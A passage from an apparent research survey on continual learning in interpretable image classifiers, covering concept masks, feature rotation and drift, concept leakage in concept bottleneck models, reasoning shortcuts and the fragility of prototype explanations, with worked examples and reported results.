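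Another control kept SAM 3 but gave it only the class name, so that the mask covered the whole object. On ImageNet-R, the average accuracy over all stages of training was 78.1% without the concept term, 81.1% with whole-object masks and 83.9% with concept masks. About half of the concept term's benefit therefore comes from locating the object, and the rest from marking particular parts of it.

Whole-object masks also did hardly better than the 80.9% scored by a version of RRR that used the same kind of relevance map as C3L. Correcting explanations with a rough outline therefore helped about as much as preserving the network's own explanations. A fairer test of steering would give a network the same concept masks without penalising its explanations, for instance by training it to predict the masks as a side task. If that network learned new classes as well as one trained with the penalty,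 the benefit would be due to the masks.

Masks also have gaps, which tend to affect the details that distinguish similar species. Elisha and colleagues report that SAM 3 misses or poorly outlines features that cover less than 2% of an image, such as the ring around a small bird's eye.

An old explanation can also need to change even if it was correct. Suppose a network has learned to recognise one kind of sparrow by its bill, and then has to learn another that differs only in a stripe above the eye. The network must now use the stripe to recognise the old sparrow too. RRR penalises this change in every stored photograph of the old sparrow, because the saved map shows little relevance where the stripe would be. C3L encourages the change if a mask such as "striped head" covers that area. If no mask does, the area counts as background, and the stability term penalises the new pattern of relevance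 much as RRR would.

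## Must a feature stay in the same place for its concept to be kept?

A network can rearrange the numbers that describe a bird without losing any information, yet the penalties described so far treat a change in features as a danger to the network's old explanations. Keeping the information is enough for accurate classification if training also updates the weights that read it. If a concept unit's weights are fixed, the information must also stay in a form that those weights can read. A person who relies on a unit's label needs that same unit to keep responding to the same thing.

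### A quarter turn

Suppose a representation has two units, labelled "red crown" and "barred wing". A photograph of a woodpecker gives the values (3, 1). The final layer scores the woodpecker's species with weights 2 and 1, so the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7.

Later training rotates the representation by a quarter turn, so that every pair (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The photograph now gives (−1, 3). Reversing the rotation recovers both numbers exactly, but the unit labelled "barred wing" now holds the crown value, and the unit labelled "red crown" holds the wing value with its sign reversed. With the old weights, the species' score drops to 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1. If training rotates the final layer's weights in the same way, they become −1 and 2, and the score is 7 again.

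A penalty on the squared change in the coordinates would be 4² + 2² = 20 for this photograph, so it discourages the rotation. A penalty on the change in the final score would be zero once the final layer had adjusted, so it does not discourage the rotation, even though the rotation makes both labels wrong. This is another way Learning without Forgetting can fail to preserve explanations.

ICICLE's penalty would also allow patch features and prototypes to rotate together. This would not harm its explanations, because a prototype gets its meaning from the image part it matches, not from a numbered unit. In CIP-Net, each prototype is a channel, so the same rotation would change what the channels mean, and the stability term would penalise it.

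### Function and representation in linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom goes in a network simple enough to analyse completely. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step between them:

output = W₂ × W₁ × input

W₁ computes the hidden representation, and W₂ is applied to it. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with Q × W₁ and W₂ with W₂ × Q⁻¹ leaves the network's output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel out. The quarter turn is one such Q, and others stretch or skew the representation.

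The analysis applies to a network that minimises squared error, has a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of its input and output, and has reached the lowest possible error. It holds for training data of any structure. Under these conditions, some solutions allow almost any hidden representation. In one example, the network places items correctly in a hierarchy while their hidden representations form the outline of an elephant. Braun and colleagues also let the weights drift among equally good solutions. A linear reader fitted to the first representation quickly became inaccurate, although the network still solved its task.

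Braun and colleagues conclude that the stability-plasticity dilemma "need not apply at the network level", because many combinations of weights and representations implement the same function. This is a good reason not to equate every change in a network's features with forgetting, but it doesn't show that a network can learn new concepts without losing old ones. The theorems describe the many ways of solving one fixed task, whereas a bird classifier needs a single set of weights that works for both old and new species. Training has to find those weights without the old photographs, and Braun and colleagues don't address how training reaches a solution.

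They also found that this freedom is limited when small random errors affect the weights, because the solutions least affected by the errors all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Two birds that are close together in one of these solutions are equally close in all the others. But the whole arrangement of inputs can still rotate or flip, so even robustness to these errors does not tie a concept to a particular unit.

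Less of this carries over to nonlinear networks. Many of them use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. A ReLU applied after the quarter turn would change (−1, 3) to (0, 3), erasing the wing value. Some changes still leave a ReLU network's outputs exactly the same. One is doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. Another is swapping two units along with their connections, and repeated swaps can put every label on the wrong unit.

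Braun and colleagues tested a looser condition on a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, requiring only that every training image keep its predicted class. Under this condition, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images until together they formed a picture of two elephants. They also made versions of the network with exactly the same outputs but with rescaled, duplicated or unused units. Random errors in the weights harmed these versions more than the original, much as the linear analysis predicts.

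### Does training erase concepts or move them?

Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary training uses this freedom. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing the best linear classifier's performance on an old task before and after the network learns a new one. If a freshly fitted classifier still does well, the information is still there, even if the network's own final layer can no longer use it. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about individual concepts.

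Filus and colleagues found the concepts with sparse autoencoders. One unit of an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things, because the network represents more features than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that converts the representation into a longer list of numbers and learns to rebuild the original from that list. Nearly all the numbers are zero for any one picture, and each entry tends to respond to one recurring pattern. Filus and colleagues used lists twice as long as the representation, with about ten non-zero entries per picture. One entry responded to penguins, another to brown, furry objects, and a less coherent one to both cats and cars. Nobody chose these patterns in advance, so they treat them as stand-ins for concepts.

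They trained an autoencoder right after the network had learned a task, and then froze it. After later training, they passed the old task's test pictures through the changed network and gave the result to the frozen autoencoder, either directly or after a linear correction:

estimated old representation = W × new representation + b

They fitted W and b on the old task's training pictures. If training had only rotated the representation, W would rotate it back. A concept counted as active if its value was above its own average in at least 5% of the old training pictures. Every concept that was active at first then fell into one or more of these classes:

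- A retained concept is still active in the changed representation, without any correction.
- A seemingly deleted concept is no longer active there.
- A recovered concept is a seemingly deleted one that becomes active again after the correction.
- A decodable concept stays inactive after the correction, but a separate linear classifier can predict it from the new representation with an F1 score above zero.
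- A lost concept is neither recovered nor decodable.

The F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of the pictures that show the concept and raises few false alarms. Filus and colleagues found no lost concepts, but they set a very low F1 threshold for calling a concept "decodable". If 50 of 1,000 pictures show a concept, a classifier that flags half of all the pictures at random will find about 25 of the 50 and reach an F1 of about 0.09, which is enough to pass. They acknowledge that a very low score may mean the concept is only marginally recoverable. One concept that responded to birds had an F1 of 0.44.

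They trained a ResNet-18 on three sequences of tasks: the ten classes of CIFAR-10 split into two tasks of five, forty classes of Tiny ImageNet (a set of small photographs) split into two tasks of twenty, and all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet split into ten tasks. They compared plain fine-tuning with three methods of reducing forgetting, none of which is an interpretability regulariser. The table shows task-aware accuracy on the CIFAR-10 sequence.

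| Training strategy | What it protects | First task, at first | First task, after the second | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | nothing | 93.3 | 66.9 | 96.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | important weights | 72.3 | 46.1 | 89.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | the old network's answers | 91.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| DER++ | stored pictures and the old answers to them | 93.4 | 85.6 | 96.5 |

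The linear correction recovered many of the seemingly deleted concepts. It worked best with Learning without Forgetting, where it reduced the share of deleted concepts on the shorter Tiny ImageNet sequence almost to zero. It worked less well with elastic weight consolidation, and recovered a smaller share still with fine-tuning and DER++. A three-layer nonlinear correction did no better overall, and in the two cases where it recovered more, it recovered only one to three more concepts.

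Accuracy was a poor guide to whether concepts could be recovered. The network trained with elastic weight consolidation lost 26 points of accuracy on the first task, while the one trained with DER++, a replay method, lost 8. Yet the concepts deleted under elastic weight consolidation were easier to recover. Filus and colleagues suggest that DER++ mainly preserves the network's outputs, while the other two protections better preserve how it organises information internally.

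As training progressed over ten tasks, more concepts became inactive under every strategy. The correction still recovered many of them, but it recovered slightly fewer under fine-tuning, DER++ and elastic weight consolidation as tasks accumulated. Under Learning without Forgetting, corrected accuracy on old tasks stayed almost constant, but accuracy across the tasks was lower, which Filus and colleagues interpret as reduced plasticity.

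A smaller experiment points the other way. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe each feature as an arrow in the representation, whose length is the strength of the feature. Training can rotate the arrow, so that an old reader misses it, or shrink it, so that other features drown it out. They measure how much of the representation a feature has to itself:

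capacity = (dot product with itself)² / sum of (dot products with every feature)²

Suppose three features share two units and have the arrows (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The capacity of (1, 0) is 1 / (1 + 0.36 + 0) = 0.74. Rotating all three arrows together doesn't change this. Halving the length of (1, 0) reduces its capacity to 0.41, and no readout can fully make up for that, because two units can't hold three separate values.

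Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. They tracked its features through training and rebuilt each old task's classifier from the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped on the others, so they concluded that the features had mostly faded rather than rotated. They call the result preliminary. Their rebuilt classifier was also a weaker test of what was left than the correction Filus and colleagues fitted on all the old training pictures. The two studies also differ in network and task size, so it is unclear how much of a typical network's forgetting is reversible.

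### A penalty that lets features turn

A designer can hold the coordinates still, which keeps every label valid but rules out harmless rearrangements that might make room for new concepts. Or the designer can let the features move and then update the labels or the reader. Gu, Shim and Shkurti (2023), in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, take a middle course. They penalise

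length of (A × new features − saved features)

where the saved features come from a frozen copy of the previous network. If the matrix A always left its input unchanged, this would be a penalty on coordinates. But A is learned along with the network, so the features can rotate, flip or stretch without increasing the penalty, as long as some linear map leads back to the old ones.

In the woodpecker example, A can turn (−1, 3) back into (3, 1), so the penalty is zero. Gu and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier with weights w separates the saved features of two old classes, and A maps the new features back closely enough, then the weights Aᵀw separate the classes in the new representation. For w = (2, 1), this gives (−1, 2), the weights that restored the woodpecker's score to 7.

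The penalty also leaves the network free to use new directions. Suppose a third unit has been zero for every bird so far, and the network begins to use it for a stripe above the eye. A sparrow's features change from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 4). A penalty on coordinates would resist this change, but A can ignore the third unit. There seem to be plenty of unused directions. In a network with 512 features trained on CIFAR-100, Gu and colleagues found that about ten directions were enough to classify the first ten classes, and about eighty for all hundred.

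They compared several versions of the penalty, each added to DER++. The figures are final average task-agnostic accuracies.

| Dataset and number of stored pictures | No feature penalty | Coordinates held | Linear map allowed | Nonlinear map allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 500 | 38.9 | 43.8 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
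| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 4,000 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 |

Holding the coordinates fixed helped in every case, and allowing a linear map added another 1.0 to 3.8 points. Allowing a nonlinear map brought no consistent further benefit. The linear map's gain is in the same direction as ICICLE's small gain from preserving similarities instead of features.

These averages mix new learning with forgetting, and Gu and colleagues don't report how well the version with fixed coordinates learned each new task. They do report this for the linear version on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored pictures. As the penalty's weight rose from 0.1 to 1, average accuracy on each task immediately after training on it fell from 87.5% to 87.2%, and forgetting fell from 16.1 to 13.2 points. At a weight of 10, accuracy fell to 83.7%, while forgetting, calculated from the formula for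 the final average, was still about 12.7 points. Even a penalty that allows rotation can therefore hinder new learning if it is too strong, and here the last increase barely reduced forgetting.

Gu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, but A could also help with explanations. Each row of A gives the weights for recomputing one old unit from the new features. In the woodpecker example, the row for "red crown" is (0, 1), so the crown value is now in the second unit. A program could attach the old label to that new direction, and the user would see no change. However, the method restarts A for every task, so finding a concept from the first of ten tasks would mean chaining nine maps, and their errors could add up.

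Another compromise restricts feature movement in only some directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) fit a sparse autoencoder after each task and find, for every stored picture, which small changes to its features would most affect the autoencoder's active entries. Their system, SAGA, penalises later movement in those directions only. *From Weights to Features* (2026) makes a related selection in language models.

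With a pretrained vision transformer, SAGA ended with 73.7% task-agnostic accuracy on ten groups of birds, compared with 68.9% for DER++, though SAGA also stored more data. With a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, SAGA reached 28.5%, compared with 36.3% for DER++.

The exact choice of directions made a modest difference. When Faber and colleagues protected sixteen directions per bird picture, accuracy was 72.6% with directions from the autoencoder and 70.7% with random ones. On CIFAR-100 with the pretrained network, directions from the classifier did better than those from the autoencoder. As the number of protected directions per picture rose from 4 to 64, accuracy on birds rose from 70.3% to 74.8%, while task-aware accuracy stayed close to 86%. There is therefore little sign that protecting up to 64 directions per picture hinders new learning in a pretrained network with replay.

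### What updating the labels would need

If the features are free to move, a program has to locate each concept again. Filus and colleagues could fit their correction because they had all the old training pictures, which many sequential learners do not keep. Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024) use no old pictures in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*. They pass the new pictures, which need no labels, through the saved network and the current one, and fit a linear map from the old features to the new. They then apply this map to the stored mean of each old class.

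In networks trained from scratch on ten tasks, moving the class means in this way raised final accuracy from 40.5% to 45.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 44.0% to 51.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it worked about as well as recomputing the means from twenty stored images per class. The moved means were still less accurate than the true ones, which Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute to fitting the map only on new classes.

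The same method could move a stored concept direction, but the bias towards new classes might matter more. If only about ten directions are important for telling ten classes apart, pictures of ten new classes may provide little information about how the rest of the representation changed. As with ICICLE's pelican-bill prototype, if no later bird has a similar part, the map has to extrapolate where the feature moved. A more dependable method would keep a small set of pictures with and without each concept, and refit the concept's direction after every task.

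A very small set may not be enough. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish deep forgetting, in which old classes are no longer linearly separable in the representation, from shallow forgetting, which a newly trained linear classifier can undo. A small store of old pictures was enough to prevent most deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took a much larger one. With only a few stored pictures, many boundaries separate those pictures perfectly, but most of them misclassify some of the pictures that were not stored. A concept would have the same problem, because many directions would fit a few photographs of curved beaks.

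Waiting to update the labels also carries a risk. Lanzillotta and colleagues show mathematically that weight decay, a common setting that shrinks a network's weights during training, gradually erases what remains of classes that no longer appear in the training data. A label that someone could have moved after the next task may be impossible to recover several tasks later. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, so they are the most promising networks for letting features move and updating the labels afterwards.

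When a label is moved to a new direction, it also has to be checked, because that direction may track something that often appears with the concept rather than the concept itself. The fidelity test used by Javadi and colleagues could do this, but it needs pictures that show the concept. Privacy rules may forbid keeping old pictures, such as medical scans. If the new pictures don't show the same concepts either, holding the coordinates still may be the only way to keep the labels trustworthy, even if the network then learns new classes less well.

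## Can new information hide behind old concept names?

A concept unit's score can carry information unrelated to its name, even when the unit is held in place. When the classifier uses that information, researchers call it leakage. A network trained under a concept penalty can then seem to learn new classes well when its concept scores have really taken on a second, unstated meaning.

### Two species with the same concepts

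Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to learn two new species, A and B, that share every named concept, including red wings. A classifier that used only the true concept labels could do no better than guess between them. But the model's scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and it can learn to score "red wing" at 0.81 for photographs of A and 0.86 for photographs of B. To a person, both scores mean "yes". The final layer can compute

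evidence for B over A = 200 × (red wing score − 0.835)

which is −5 for A and +5 for B. A standard classifier turns that into a 99.3% probability for the right species in each case.

The concept penalty does little to prevent this. For a concept that is present, the usual penalty is −log(score), which is 0.211 at 0.81 and 0.151 at 0.86. Lowering A's score from 0.86 to 0.81 therefore adds 0.06 to the penalty, or 0.0006 to the total loss at λ = 0.01, the weight Koh and colleagues used for birds. The same change lets the final layer reduce the classification loss from 0.693, the value for a 50/50 guess, to 0.007. The final layer doesn't need a weight as large as 200, since a hundred concepts with the same small gap and weights of 2 would give the same result.

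This counts as plasticity by the usual measures, because accuracy on the new task is high right after training. But the explanation "this is B because it has red wings" is wrong, since A has red wings too. When a person confirms that the wings are red and sets the score to 1, the evidence for B rises to +33 and the model classifies every bird of species A as B.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage as the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the class:

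leakage = max(0, I(predicted concept; class) / H(class) − I(true concept; class) / H(class))

H is the information needed to identify the class, and I is how much of that information the concept supplies. Telling two equally common species apart takes one bit. The true "red wing" label supplies none of that bit and the predicted score supplies all of it, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible value.

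### How much can leak through a few scores?

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by giving models too few concepts. The task was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays, for which doctors had defined ten concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one of the ten and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. The table shows the typical error in the grade (root mean square error).

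| Training | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts jointly | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Final part on predicted scores | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Final part on true values | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with a single concept did almost as well as one with all ten, almost regardless of which concept it was, so most of the information it used to grade the knee can't have been the concept itself. The separately trained models performed much more like the predictor given true concept values. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore suggested that training the final part on true values may be the only way for a concept bottleneck to work as intended.

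Leakage can occur even when the concept units are trained without reference to the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, although the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%.

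This works because a concept's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two digits can both be clearly not a 4 and still lie at different distances from that boundary, so the scores preserve part of the layout of the data. The concepts don't have to be meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues drew 100 random dividing planes through the space of pixel values and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. A classifier told odd digits from even ones in 78.3% of cases when given yes-or-no labels for these concepts, and in 92.4% when given the predicted scores.

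A large concept layer can therefore separate new classes that its concepts do not describe, even if every unit stays frozen. This may partly explain why CI-CBM stayed fairly accurate without most of its concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested the label-free design that CI-CBM builds on by shuffling the CLIP scores that the units learn to match. A model that depended on the meaning of its concepts should then fall to chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The label-free model instead leaked strongly, because its final layer used class information in the continuous scores. The fidelity test wouldn't reveal this leakage, since a unit can match its own label better than any other and still carry class information.

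*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares soft models, which pass on scores, with hard models, whose final part accepts only yes or no and learns from the true labels. The figures are percentages of bird photographs.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
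| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The first row is less extreme than it looks, because getting every concept right is a strict test. A model that was right on each concept 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right in only about 3% of photographs. Still, the model that predicted concepts worst was among the best at naming species. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the soft joint models became less accurate and the hard ones more accurate.

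The hard model in the last row predicts each concept from the photograph and the concepts it has already predicted, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. That recovered nearly all the accuracy that leakage had provided. But Havasi and colleagues used concept labels that were enough to identify the species. Species A and B would have identical labels during training, so a hard model would have no basis for choosing between them. Blocking leakage would show that the model had failed to learn the difference, but it wouldn't fix that failure.

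### Correct answers from wrong concepts

A network can also get a concept entirely wrong and still give every answer correctly. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, using networks that recognise concepts in an image and then apply a fixed logical rule to them. In one task, the network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The first group of examples contains four sums: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12.

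A network that recognises every digit correctly gets all four sums right. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, both 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 also gets them right. It reads 0 + 6 as 1 + 5, 4 + 6 as 5 + 5, 2 + 8 as 3 + 7 and 4 + 8 as 5 + 7, and the totals stay the same. The training loss is the same for both networks. They give different answers only on new combinations such as 2 + 4, which the second network adds up to 8. Marconato and colleagues call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. Rounding the concept scores to yes or no would not remove them.

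Learning in sequence creates more opportunities for shortcuts. In another test, the network had to decide whether two objects had the same colour or shape, and each of five tasks introduced two new colours and two new shapes. If the first task has only grey and red objects and the second only green and blue ones, the network can represent green as grey and blue as red without making a mistake in either task. It fails once a green object appears beside a grey one. Without concept labels, accuracy on new combinations was about 10% for the digits and 25% for the objects.

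Marconato and colleagues propose a remedy called COOL. It uses a few examples with concept labels to learn the right concepts, and it stores the network's concept probabilities with each replay example. A penalty then keeps the current probabilities close to the stored ones. They compared COOL with DER, a simpler method related to DER++ that replays old answers. COOL's concept accuracy was higher than DER's by about 30 points on the digits and 60 on the objects, and its accuracy on new combinations was higher by about 40 and 60 points, respectively. Concept labels for 1% of the training examples were enough, or about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects.

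DER did poorly even with concept labels. The network learned good concepts for one task and then corrupted them while learning the next, because it could reproduce the replayed answers without keeping them. But rehearsing concepts preserves whatever meaning they had when the program stored them, so the network needs the labels before that point. Elisha and colleagues raised the same difficulty about saved relevance maps.

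Correct concepts also helped with later tasks. In a longer digit sequence that allowed no shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues measured forward transfer, the benefit of earlier training for later tasks. It was 83.2% with COOL and 44.5% with DER, although DER's results varied widely between runs.

### Similar vectors that don't look similar

Prototypes can also mislead, though they seem safer than names because a person can look at the stored image part. The network compares vectors, and two patches with similar vectors may not look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this for ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They changed the pixels of correctly classified bird photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes so that a prototype showing a bird's head would match another place, such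 as the bird's stomach, better than the head.

A photograph counted as a success if any of its five best-matching prototypes could be moved. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately disturbed images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

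Their second experiment is more relevant to ordinary use, because nobody is likely to disturb bird photographs on purpose. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained the network on the mixture. It scored between 80% and 82% on test photographs prepared in the same way, but only between 45% and 50% on the uncompressed originals. The network had partly learned to recognise compression, while its explanations still highlighted heads and wings.

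Groups of classes that arrive at different times may well come from different cameras or hospitals, which would give a sequential learner the same kind of cue. If an old prototype's score depends on such a cue, ICICLE's penalty will preserve that dependence. In this experiment, compressing a random half of the training photographs mostly solved the problem, with accuracy between 74% and 78% on both versions of the test set, but this kind of fix requires someone to have thought of the cue.

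User studies give further reason for doubt. *HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation, including ProtoPNet's, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust the predictions, even wrong ones, but did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asked for finely graded ratings, which differ a lot between people, and hid the similarity scores that the network uses. These objections could change how ProtoPNet compares with other methods, but they don't show that people can detect a bad match, so a prototype staying in place is not enough to show that the explanation is stable.

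### Giving extra information a place of its own

If the network will carry unnamed information anyway, a designer can leave part of the representation unlabelled and free to change. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate. It also argues that the unnamed information does no harm as long as correcting a concept still has the right effect.

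On the 200 bird species with only 22 named concepts, a strict model whose final part was trained on true concept values reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional free units reached 73.3%. It scored a photograph with a given concept higher than one without it 93.7% of the time, nearly as often as the strict model (93.9%).

Adding free units was not enough to achieve this. Large models of this type hardly responded to corrections until Espinosa Zarlenga changed the loss to

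classification error + λ₁ × concept error + λ₂ × classification error after correcting every concept

For species A and B, the last term removes the hidden code. Once the program sets "red wing" to 1 for both, the difference between 0.81 and 0.86 disappears. The network can then tell the birds apart only through the free units, so training favours encoding the distinction there. With this term, the free-unit model gained more from corrections than the strict model did.

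Mahinpei and colleagues had found that adding a spare, unlabelled unit without such a term helped little. Their task was to tell whether at least two of three independent concepts were present. A classifier given the true labels for only two of the concepts reached 75% accuracy, because it had to guess whenever the two disagreed. A soft model with units for those two exceeded 90%, because the units also leaked information about the third. When they added an unlabelled third unit, it did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the labelled units remained impure.

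Havasi and colleagues added a free channel of 100 yes-or-no units to a hard model. The channel closed the accuracy gap to the leaky soft models when the concept list was incomplete. Corrections worked about as well as in a model trained with every concept, though less well with only one or two groups of concepts. The researchers also trained a small network to estimate the channel's values from the concepts alone, so a user can get a less accurate prediction that depends only on named concepts.

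Concept embeddings attach the free information to each concept. The network computes two vectors for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the score:

concept vector = score × present vector + (1 − score) × absent vector

Suppose the score is 0.8, the present vector is (1, 4) and the absent vector is (0, 1). The mixture is (0.8, 3.4), and correcting the score to 1 gives (1, 4). A photograph of another species might have the present vector (1, 7), and the same correction would keep the two species distinct. If the concept were a single number, correcting it to 1 in both photographs would erase the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga found that models that use vectors respond to corrections as well as or better than the strict model, even with 22 concepts. But models trained without random corrections hardly responded at all.

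Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) take the opposite position in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They argue that a unit can predict its concept while also encoding other information, and they propose penalising that other information. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports more leakage, on the measure defined above, for concept embeddings (0.098) than for an ordinary concept bottleneck (0.052), in a single training run. In the same comparison, a model that predicts the class directly from the image scored 0.002, so a low value shows only that the extra information does not pass through the concept scores.

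*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a third design, which adds unlabelled concepts and has the network compute a new weight for every concept in every photograph. The class score is a weighted sum, so a correction changes it by the concept's weight times the change in the concept's score. But the weights also come from the photograph, so they can carry unnamed information even though the explanation looks simple. For example, the network could give "red wing" a different weight for A than for B.

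None of these three designs was tested on classes that arrive in sequence. The nearest case is MuCIL, whose concept vectors also contain information beyond what their names describe. Without replayed concept labels, MuCIL stayed accurate on bird classes it had learned earlier, even though its concept scores no longer explained its answers.

### Can the decision bypass the concepts?

Debot and Marra measured how much models rely on the free part by replacing its value with one that does not depend on the photograph. The score is the fraction of answers that stay the same, so a lower score means more reliance. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were the two digits to be added and nothing else was needed.

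Sometimes the final layer is too simple to compute the right output without the free units. For instance, a weighted sum of two concepts can't express "exactly one of them is present". The free units can represent the two combinations that satisfy this rule, and the final layer can then add them up. A model with a simple, readable final layer may therefore depend more on unnamed information than a model with a complex one.

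One remedy is to limit the size of the free part. In Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison, models with small free channels usually still responded to corrections, and Havasi and colleagues found no useful gain beyond 100 units on bird data. But limiting size doesn't guarantee a fix, because in a two-class task a single free unit can encode the class on its own.

Another approach is to make the free part uncorrelated with the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that information about one concept still leaked into units assigned to others. Uncorrelated values can depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its correlation with x² is zero, although x determines x². Debot and Marra add that removing all concept information from the free part lowers accuracy when a simple final layer needs combinations of concepts. Removing it also doesn't stop the remaining free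 information from dominating the decision.

Debot and Marra instead penalise the difference between the model's predictions with and without the free part. When models classified photographs of celebrities as young or not, the best model with this penalty reached 84.75% accuracy and the best without it 84.94%. The largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". The penalty also made models respond more to corrections, and it reduced reliance on the free part more than randomly switching it off during training did.

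This penalty can be counterproductive when a network has to learn something new. If A and B differ only in the free part, the network can't tell them apart without it, so a strong penalty makes the network less likely to learn the distinction at all. The network could also satisfy the penalty by moving the distinction back into the "red wing" score. Debot and Marra treat concept scores as interpretable on the assumption that other measures prevent leakage.

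Espinosa Zarlenga replies to the objection by comparing weights. For each species, the model with 500 free units shared on average 4.31 of its five largest weights with the strict model. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and the free-unit model trained without corrections shared only 2.01 with the strict one. This is good evidence that the model trained with corrections used the named concepts. But hundreds of smaller weights together could still have mattered more, as they did for the sayornis photograph that Yu and colleagues examined.

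### Correcting only some of the concepts

People who check a prediction rarely correct every concept, and a partial correction can make the prediction worse. Suppose the "red crown" unit is wrong in one photograph out of ten, and a free unit is 1 in exactly those photographs. A classifier that reverses "red crown" whenever the free unit is 1 is always right. But if a person corrects "red crown" and leaves the free unit at 1, the classifier reverses the corrected value and misidentifies the bird.

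Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this kind of harm can be arbitrarily large even when Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage hold almost exactly. Those conditions require the free part to contain the information that the concepts lack, and each concept's own information to be stored where correcting the concept changes it. They do not constrain how the classifier responds to a combination of values that did not appear in training.

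Verghese and colleagues then trained models with free units on the birds, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. When training included the error after full correction, correcting all the concepts did not raise the error on average. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the error was at some point higher than with no correction. Adding a penalty for each correction that increased the error reduced this share to 51.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

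The harm was usually small. The largest increase in the classification loss along the way averaged 0.0054 before the extra penalty and 0.0004 after it. But the harm was greater when the named concepts left more of the difference between species unexplained. A sequential learner faces this problem whenever new species arrive before anyone has named the features that distinguish them, which is also when a person is most likely to want to correct the learner.

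## How much new learning is lost compared with unconstrained training?

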